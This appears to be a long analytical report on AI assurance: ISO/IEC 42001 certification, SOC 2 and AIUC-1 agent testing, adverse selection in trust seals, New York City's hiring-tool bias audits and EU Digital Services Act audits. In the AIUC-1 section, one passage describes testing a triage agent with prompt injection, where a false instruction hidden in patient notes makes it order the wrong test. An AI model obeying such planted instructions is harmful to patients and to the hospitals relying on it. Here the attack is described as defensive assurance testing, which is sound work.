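In February 2017, the Court held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty under the medical device directive then in force to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the role of notified bodies is to protect the devices' end users. Whether a patient can claim damages from a negligent body depends on national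 law. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

The PIP case shows that an approved quality system may reveal little about the product. PIP had acceptable procedures on paper but followed different ones in the factory. A similar substitution is easier with software, since a vendor can show a notified body one version of a model and send customers another within minutes. The case is still a poor argument for self-declaration, because a company willing to deceive inspectors would readily sign a false statement.

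The EU's 2017 change to medical device law requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the manufacturers' products. This will apply to the triage vendor, although a useful sample of its software would have to be the version hospitals are running. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits and permits extra tests but does not require any visit to be unannounced, so the maker of the stadium cameras may know the date of every inspection in advance.

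## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is a voluntary international standard for managing AI that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. Companies seek certification mainly to reassure business customers. The certificate gives them no legal right to sell a product, unlike those in the EU AI Act. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, says the certificate's holders include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM, and calls it AI's first global trust mark.

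The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when something goes wrong. A certificate confirms that the organisation has such a process, not that any model is safe, accurate or fair. If the triage vendor had one, the hospital would know that somebody at the vendor is responsible for tracking missed emergencies, but not how many the model misses. The vendor could probably find that the model misses 8% of urgent patients, record the risk, decide to accept it and still keep its certificate.

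### From the scope statement to renewal

The company first writes a scope statement naming the products and activities its management system covers. ServiceNow, which sells software for running office work, limits its certificate to the management system behind its ServiceNow AI products. Microsoft announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Business Chat. The triage vendor could certify its management of an appointment chatbot and leave out the triage model. It could then truthfully advertise that it holds an ISO 42001 certificate, and a busy purchasing office might not check which products the certificate covers.

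Next, the company assesses its risks and chooses controls, which are measures to address them. An annex to the standard lists 38, covering areas such as data quality, staff concerns and information for users. The company records its choice in a "statement of applicability" and justifies whatever it leaves out, so two certified companies may have quite different controls. The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, and conduct internal audits. An ISO 42001 certificate therefore depends on self-assessment, impact assessment and audit.

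An outside certifier then audits the company in two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Stage 1 covers the documents and the design of the management system. At the triage vendor, the auditor might look for a written procedure for handling complaints from hospitals. Stage 2 covers how the system works in practice, so the auditor might pick ten complaints and check whether staff followed the procedure.

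If the company passes both stages, it receives a certificate valid for three years. The certifier returns every year for a smaller "surveillance" audit, and the company needs a renewal audit at the end of the term.

### Who checks the certifier

Private certifiers, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, and accreditation bodies approve the certifiers. Schellman, an American firm accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, certified Anthropic, and Mastermind, accredited by the International Accreditation Service, certified Microsoft. Britain's national accreditation service approved its first ISO 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution (BSI), in January 2026.

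Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that a new certification market needs specific criteria for the competence of certifiers' staff. ISO 42006 came 19 months after ISO 42001, and certifiers had already issued certificates by then, including one that Anthropic announced six months earlier. The early audits were not necessarily poor, because the general rules already applied, but accreditors had to judge AI expertise using drafts of the new standard or their own criteria.

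This chain protects reasonably well against an incompetent or corrupt certifier, but it does not require anyone to run the triage model on any patient's record.

### What Anthropic's certificate covers

Anthropic (2025) described its certificate as independent validation that it had a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as one element of the framework. An ISO 42001 auditor checks whether the company has suitable testing procedures and follows them. The certificate therefore does not mean that Schellman found that Claude behaves as intended, which would be a much stronger finding.

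To find out what the certificate covers, a buyer has to read the certificate itself, which Anthropic keeps on its Trust Center website. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor its entry in a public register, the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), gives the scope. Anthropic lists ISO 42001 on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the programming interface that other companies build on. The page refers users of the free and individual plans to a separate article, so those users shouldn't assume that the certificate covers their plans.

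The certificate also does not show whether Anthropic made the right decisions about catastrophic risk, where they matter most. A three-year certificate from January 2025 would normally last until January 2028, and Anthropic has already released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in that period. An auditor could check that Anthropic had made someone responsible for judging whether Mythos 5.2 had crossed its threshold for novel biological weapons, and that this person had recorded the reasons. But ISO 42001 has no rule for deciding whether the judgement was right, so even perfect surveillance audits would not resolve Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic decides by feel.

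OpenAI is more open about scope. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which security and privacy frameworks apply to each product. ChatGPT Enterprise has ticks for all three frameworks in its group, while ChatGPT Business has only two. The list has no column for ISO 42001, although CEPA names OpenAI as a holder. The list may be incomplete or CEPA may be mistaken, so a customer who needs this certificate should ask OpenAI for a copy.

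### Adding quarterly tests

ISO 42001 has two weaknesses as evidence about a product. The auditor does not closely examine how the system behaves, and the system may change long before the next audit. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, announced a joint offering that tries to fix both. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

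In AICPA's SOC 2 examination, licensed accountants assess a company's controls over its information systems using AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the institute is revising these criteria. The accountants give their opinion in a report, which vendors often advertise as if it were a certificate.

AIUC's part is AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that it launched in 2025. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes the procedure, which usually takes four to eight weeks:

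1. The company chooses the agents to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps in its policies and safeguards.
2. AIUC helps the company close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent for faults such as invented facts, data leaks, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools.
4. An auditor, such as Schellman, reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

Suppose the triage vendor adds an agent that orders blood tests for waiting patients. A SOC 2 examination could check who at the vendor can change the agent's access to hospital records. An AIUC tester could try an attack called prompt injection, hiding a false instruction in a patient's notes to see whether the agent orders the wrong test. When the accounting firm KPMG (2026) had one of its AI platforms certified in August, the platform went through more than 900 technical tests.

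An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if AIUC tests the agent at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by the software vendor Fin.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A company's management of AI, within a stated scope | Controls over information systems | A particular AI agent and the controls around it |
| Who writes the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
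| Who examines | An accredited certifier | Licensed accountants | AIUC for the tests, an auditor for the other evidence |
| Must the examiner test the AI's behaviour? | No | No | Yes |
| How often | Every year, with renewal after three | Usually every year | Tests every quarter, an audit every year |

The tests are an improvement because someone outside the vendor tries to make the agent fail. Repeating them quarterly partly addresses the problem of results going out of date. If the vendor replaces the underlying model the day after a test, hospitals may use an untested combination for nearly three months. That is much better than a year, but still a long time for products built on frontier models, which developers sometimes replace within weeks.

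The vendor also controls the scope of AIUC-1 certification. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. Zeltser advises buyers to identify the exact agent and model version, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

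AIUC-1 is weaker than ISO 42001 on independence. AIUC writes the criteria, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a good answer for losses their policies cover, but it is less convincing for harm that never leads to a claim, such as when a patient waits too long and never learns that software was the reason.

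AIUC also helps repair the controls it later tests. In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) writes that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls under review. Desai, who heads Schellman, welcomes the AICPA and AIUC offering and does not apply this remark to it, but the remark fits AIUC's role well. Schellman emphasises that it assesses but does not advise. It also has a stake in the matter as AIUC's first accredited auditor.

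### When a seal attracts the wrong companies

A certificate can be a bad sign if it is cheap and the certifier is lenient. Economists call this adverse selection, which happens when an offer appeals most to the people that those making it least want to attract. For example, health insurance sold at a single price attracts mostly the sick.

Suppose 100 companies sell triage software, 80 of them careful and 20 careless, and hospitals find it hard to tell them apart. A certifier sells a seal for $5,000 to anyone who fills in a form. Most careful companies have satisfied customers to recommend them, so the seal would bring them little new business, and only 20 of the 80 buy it. The careless companies have no such recommendations, and 15 of them buy it. A stricter certifier with the same applicants might reject 12 of those 15 careless companies.

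| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Share that is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient certifier, with seal | 20 | 15 | 43% |
| Lenient certifier, without seal | 60 | 5 | 8% |
| Strict certifier, with seal | 20 | 3 | 13% |
| Strict certifier, without seal | 60 | 17 | 22% |

With the lenient certifier, a hospital that picks at random among companies with the seal is more than five times as likely to get a careless one as a hospital that picks among companies without it. The seal becomes a useful sign of care when the certifier is strict, even though careful companies are no more likely to apply than before. In practice, a strict certifier would probably also discourage some careless companies from applying.

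Edelman (2009) found this pattern in a real market, as reported in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications*. TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman compared its decisions with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically checked websites for dangers such as spam and harmful downloads, for more than 500,000 leading sites from a large internet provider's records. According to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites, so it wasn't just due to the many small sites that have no use for a seal.

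TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when Edelman published a first version. It said that on average 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website before certification. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's conclusion. If the applicants were much worse than average, TRUSTe could have rejected 12%, improved the others and still ended up with a worse group than the sites that never applied. Its seal may have been more useful for improving the certified sites than as a signal to visitors.

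TRUSTe could have made the better argument that its standards concerned how sites use personal information, while SiteAdvisor also looked for other dangers. A site could keep its privacy promises and still offer a harmful download. But most visitors who see a seal about trust probably don't expect its criteria to leave out harmful downloads, so the result matters to them regardless of TRUSTe's criteria. About 5% of the sealed sites were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, so a visitor would seldom have had reason to doubt the seal. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

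Edelman (2006) blamed the business model, arguing that a certifier is unlikely to set tough rules if it earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection. Certifiers can also neglect checks on existing customers. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual re-checks between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it performed them.

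But Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* also found that BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, was a positive though limited sign of a trustworthy site. ISO 14001, ISO's standard for environmental management, is closer to ISO/IEC 42001 because it also certifies procedures and sets no limit on pollution. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for each facility's earlier emissions and record of obeying the law. It is still hard to rule out completely that companies already improving were more likely to seek the certificate.

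So a management certificate can be associated with better results even when the auditor doesn't measure those results. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for ISO 42001. Potoski and Prakash could use official pollution records, but there is no equivalent public record of how often each company's AI fails.

ISO 42001 is less prone to adverse selection than TRUSTe's seal was, because a two-stage audit costs more than filling in a form and accreditors supervise the certifiers. But the cost keeps out companies for reasons unrelated to quality. CEPA expects small vendors to struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. Careful start-ups may therefore go without a certificate, while large companies can easily afford one even if they are careless.

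### What the public takes from a certificate

The British government commissioned Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) to find out how ordinary people understand these checks. The researchers recruited 35 people across the UK, and each took part in two online focus groups a week apart. The second covered four uses of AI with different levels of risk. The study can show how people reason, though its sample is too small to show how common an opinion is in Britain.

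Participants liked certification. Most said that knowing a product was certified would be enough for them to trust it, provided the certifier was independent and expert. They cared at least as much about who did the checking as about how it was done. They thought checks done only by a profit-seeking developer would not be trustworthy.

Risk made a large difference. People trusted face recognition for unlocking a phone without needing to hear about assurance, but hearing about it was not enough for self-driving cars, and many wanted to see other people use them first. Patients would probably be similarly cautious about the triage model, since participants worried particularly about healthcare and wrong diagnoses. A certificate may therefore do little to reassure patients about high-risk uses, where the hospital most wants their trust. Their caution is sensible if the certificate covers only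 how the company manages AI.

The preference for shortcuts is more worrying. Participants mentioned the padlock symbol in web browsers as a sign that someone had checked a site and it was safe to use. The padlock meant that the connection was encrypted, and a fraudulent shop could have one too. People who read a padlock this way are unlikely to look up the scope statement of an ISO 42001 certificate. Thinks Insight & Strategy advised the government to promote who does the assurance more than what it involves. That would suit the public's habits, but it would make a narrow certificate from a respected body easier to mistake for a broad one.

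### Certifying the assessors

If people rely on who does the checking, the assessors' competence matters a great deal. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts about making AI assurance a profession, with training, examinations and codes of conduct, for *Going pro?*, a study published jointly by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assessor needs technical knowledge, a command of the law and experience of managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each is needed and who should award qualifications.

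The study concludes that certifying assessors is "not a silver bullet". Interviewees feared that certification might not make practice consistent enough to raise its quality. Some welcomed standards but said they can narrow what an assessor looks at.

A qualification cannot make an assessor independent either. Anthropic paid Schellman to certify it. Schellman was a third party by the definition that IEC (2025) uses, but a second party by that of Groves and colleagues.

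ISACA, an association of IT auditors, already offers a qualification in AI auditing to people who hold certain accounting or audit credentials, according to Datacentre Solutions' *ISACA launches 'groundbreaking' advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Certification*. The qualification covers governance and risk, the operation of AI, and audit techniques. This route will produce assessors sooner than training people from scratch, but it favours those who know how to examine records over those who know how models fail. Desai argues that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

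Groves and colleagues recommend modular "tracks" instead of a single qualification for everything. An assessor with a healthcare track would know to ask how the triage vendor's doctors decided which patients were urgent, while one who specialised in hiring might accept the doctors' labels as fact.

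## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City required outside audits of some AI systems before a profession of AI assessors had formed. Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Enforcement began in July 2023, and that same year BSA told the US government that the field was too immature for compulsory audits. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), no other government had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

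### Which tools and which auditors

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, published as *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The rules cover software that produces a simple output about an applicant, such as a score, label or ranking, if a computer at least partly chose the inputs and their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Auditing Work* that the rules therefore exclude a formula whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

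The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. This is the case if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

An employer that uses applicant-ranking software together with an interview and a written test needs an audit if the software's score counts for 40% of the decision and the other two count for 30% each. If all three count equally, it doesn't need one unless it also lets the score override its interviewers' judgments. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, noticed within two weeks that the definition seemed to let employers use some tools without an audit.

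The law applies only to jobs based at least part-time at an office in the city, or remote jobs attached to one. It covers early screening as well as the final decision. But DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), excludes software that searches for people who have not yet applied.

An auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, it also cannot work for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either. The vendor may still commission the audit of its own product, so the auditor may hope to be hired again the next year. The field experiment in Gujarat tested how that kind of dependence affects audits. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, although a commenter in its *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated* asked it to set professional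 standards for auditors.

### How the impact ratio works

The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job:

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
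| Women | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.625 |

Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these tools, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and divides the rates in the same way. The auditor repeats the calculation for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories and the 14 combinations of the two, so a full audit has 23 ratios.

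American employers usually read these numbers with the "four-fifths rule" in mind. Under federal guidelines, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio of 0.625 is well below 0.8. To reach 0.8, the employer would have had to select 128 women instead of 100.

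The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace civil rights laws, has called the 0.8 threshold "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and a higher one doesn't rule it out. Federal support for the whole approach has also weakened. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcement based on disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

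Local Law 144 uses the formula but sets no passing score. Employers must disclose the ratio, but DCWP confirms that no result obliges them to stop using a tool or repair it. DCWP's rule gives the example of a hypothetical tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and produces a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might well be violating other anti-discrimination laws.

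### What the ratio leaves out

The required calculations cover only sex, race and ethnicity, and omit other characteristics that employment law protects, such as disability, age and religion. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. An audit limited to the required calculations would not have included a comparison by age.

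The audit also doesn't have to test validity, which in hiring means whether people with high scores do the job better. A tool that picked applicants at random would get nearly perfect ratios in a large enough sample, but it would be useless to the employer and arbitrary for the applicants.

The scoring rate can miss bias among the highest-scoring applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 16 men and four women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. The employer doesn't have to publish the interview ratio if the tool only assigns scores.

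The notice must tell candidates how to request another selection process, if one is available, but the employer does not have to offer one. A candidate who gets a human reviewer has no impact ratio for that reviewer, and so cannot tell whether the reviewer is more biased than the software.

### 391 employers and 18 audits

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

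The data can't show how many of the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool is covered, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided. An employer with no published audit may use no such tool, or may give the tool too little weight for the law to apply. It may also be looking for an auditor, be unaware of the law, or be hiding a bad result. Some of these employers are breaking the law and others are not, but an outsider can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance".

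Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it complied by not using automated hiring tools for jobs in the city, though it used them elsewhere. This is one of the few signs that the law changed anyone's behaviour, but whether candidates benefited depends on how fair the company's recruiters are.

The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers emailed. But a real job seeker would probably find even less than the students did. The students clicked through an average of 19 pages looking for an audit report, and fewer than a third of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports.

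Suspiciously few of the published impact ratios, nine of 386, were below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Auditors interviewed for the companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups but took it down before the Cornell study began.

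A cautious lawyer might well advise an employer to withhold its audit. The highest fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit. No federal body had promised leniency to employers that published their results. The withholding of audits is better evidence than BSA offered for its view that the prospect of publication affects what companies record. It concerns a different effect, however, because these employers did commission the audits.

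### How good the published audits are

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. Each audit covered one tool for one type of position. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine out of 386 in the earlier study, because an audit can contain 20 or more ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one is low.

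The main weakness was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change the results by assuming that every unknown applicant belonged to the group in question. In the example above, suppose another 100 people applied without stating their sex. If all were women and the tool rejected them all, women's selection rate would fall to 100 out of 500, or 20%, and their ratio to 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 40% and the ratio 1.0. The published ratio of 0.625 is therefore consistent with anything from a severe disparity to none.

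Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that reported the number of unknowns could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the share was 28%. The second figure is more realistic, but people who withhold their race or sex may differ from those who state it, so neither figure is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

An auditor who has data on too few real applicants may use test data, and DCWP sets no requirements for how it is produced. About 16% of the reports relied on test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results cannot show how the tool treats people. Another report used data that gave every group the same selection rate.

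Audits that use real data can also mislead, because employers may rely on an audit that pools records from several users of the same tool, as long as they contribute their own records or have never used the tool. A bank's audit might therefore be based mostly on an airline's applicants, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

Some mistakes were basic. An impact ratio cannot exceed 1 under the city's definition, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, generally because the auditor had not compared every group with the group selected at the highest rate. One auditor reported whether tools had "passed", although the law has no pass mark, even when the data lacked the sex or race of most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

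### What auditors told researchers

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024 and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They blamed unclear definitions of key terms, such as who counts as an independent auditor, and the law's reliance on transparency, which does not stop employers from using biased tools. In their account, industry lobbying narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where some of the researchers work, reports that they found only about 20 employers in the city with a published audit.

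The auditors' most practical difficulty was access to data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, but most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and know how the model works. The city mostly has no power over vendors based elsewhere, and DCWP says that a vendor is not responsible for an audit of its tool. An auditor hired by an employer may therefore have to request records from a company that has no obligation to provide them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

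The interviewees also disagreed about who is a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four roles, each offering different services, among people who all do the same legally required job. More than half of the interviewees brought up the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that their clients still expected them to address. Not every auditor agreed to an interview, and those unhappy with the law may have been more eager to talk. But the interviewees' complaints about data match what Gerchick and colleagues later found in the audits.

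### The State Comptroller checks the enforcer

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells audits under the law, so stricter enforcement would bring it business.

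DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving auditors' independence or data. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't show how many others should have.

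DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants seldom know that software ranked them and most callers who tried to complain would have reached the wrong office. DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

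Sources disagree on whether DCWP could have looked for violations on its own. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that it has this power but rarely uses it.

DCWP has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale dated 17 November, describes his first ten months. DCWP has received more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decisions are among Levine's early priorities. It remains unclear whether this has led to any fines under Local Law 144, or whether the city has amended the law in 2026.

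### What employers and vendors object to

One commenter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that an audit based solely on impact ratios treats any difference between groups as bias. If a job requires an electrician's licence and fewer women than men hold one, a fair tool will still select fewer women. The objection is correct, and it is a good reason not to treat a ratio below 0.8 as proof of bias. It is a weaker reason not to publish the ratio, since the employer can publish an explanation of the licence requirement with it. A validity test would answer the objection better than withholding the ratio, but the city didn't require one.

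The same commenter asked what happens when interviews make up 90% of a candidate's score and a machine-learning tool 10%. The final rule kept the test of relative weight. This suits employers who want to avoid an audit, but it leaves others unsure how to measure the weight of a score that a recruiter glances at before deciding.

Another dispute was over how to treat small groups. In the city's own example of a résumé-screening tool, seven of 17 Native American women advance, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been about 0.9. Such a ratio is too unstable to support a claim of discrimination, and the final rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, the published ratios often leave out Indigenous applicants. In the Cornell sample, a fifth of all ratios were missing for this reason. Auditors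 could instead publish the ratio with a margin of error, or combine several years of data.

Employers' strongest objection to the law is the legal risk it creates. The law requires them to publish evidence that others can use against them and offers nothing in return, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.7 is worse off than one that quietly decides its tool is exempt. The affirmative defence that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce proposed to NTIA would reduce this disadvantage, but it would also make it somewhat harder for applicants to win lawsuits.

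### Would better enforcement be enough?

Most of the disappointment with Local Law 144 comes from its scope and enforcement, and it would be unfair to blame auditing itself where employers never commissioned an audit. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all, including old versions, on one page. An inspector could then list the employers that use such tools and check which were missing from the page.

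These reforms would produce many more audits without making each one better. Auditors would still face missing data, unhelpful vendors and clients who decide whether to rehire them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose firm Eticas built software for complying with the law, also list data reliability among the problems to solve. A legislature could address some of these problems, for example by requiring vendors to hand over records or by banning randomly generated scores.

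The most obvious omission is a minimum ratio, which Wright and colleagues suggest adding even though any number would be somewhat arbitrary. Audits would then be tests that a tool can fail, rather than only disclosures. But the city currently lets employers limit an audit to a particular period or region if they explain why, and a minimum would give them a strong reason to choose the period when their tool did best. The city would therefore need to tighten its data rules before setting a minimum.

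## Yearly audits of large platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission names the companies that need an audit. This avoids a problem with New York's audit law, which leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, so outsiders can't tell who is breaking it. The Commission designates online platforms and search engines that reach at least 45 million people in the EU every month, about 10% of the population. The list includes Facebook, TikTok, X, Zalando and Wikipedia. In August 2026, the Commission added Roblox, Reddit and ChatGPT, the last as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

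Most of these services use AI to recommend posts, videos or products and to find content that breaks their rules. The DSA requires each company to assess its own risks every year, hire an independent auditor and publish the results. It doesn't require anyone to approve the software before launch, whereas the AI Act does for some products.

### The yearly sequence

Suppose a video platform's recommender system, the software that chooses what to show next, sends teenagers who watch one dieting video a long series of them. The DSA would deal with this in five steps:

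1. *Risk assessment (Article 34)*: the platform studies the "systemic risks" of its service, such as illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health or minors. It must consider how its recommender, moderation and advertising systems affect these risks, so it should find the dieting problem.
2. *Mitigation (Article 35)*: it takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, for example by limiting how many such videos appear in a row.
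3. *Audit (Article 37)*: an independent organisation, which the platform chooses and pays, examines whether the platform complied with these and dozens of other duties, from labelling advertisements to answering complaints.
4. *Response*: if the auditor recommends changes, the platform has a month to report what it will do and to justify any refusal.
5. *Publication*: within three months of receiving the audit report, the platform publishes it with the risk assessment and the response.

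The platform must also assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to affect them critically.

The auditor gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative on each duty. "Positive with comments" means that the platform complies but should improve something. Any opinion other than positive must come with recommendations and a timetable. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative, so the overall opinion doesn't show how many duties the platform failed.

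The auditor must reach these opinions with "a reasonable level of assurance", according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). In accounting, this is the higher of the two usual levels. The auditor needs enough evidence to make a serious mistake unlikely, but doesn't guarantee the result.

### What the auditors concluded

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, an analysis for the DSA Observatory at the University of Amsterdam. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the opinions in the first two rounds:

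| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 16 | 19 |
| Overall opinion positive with comments | 1 (Wikipedia) | 1 (Snapchat) |
| Overall opinion positive | 0 | 1 (Stripchat, an adult site) |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 (Facebook and Instagram) |
| Individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
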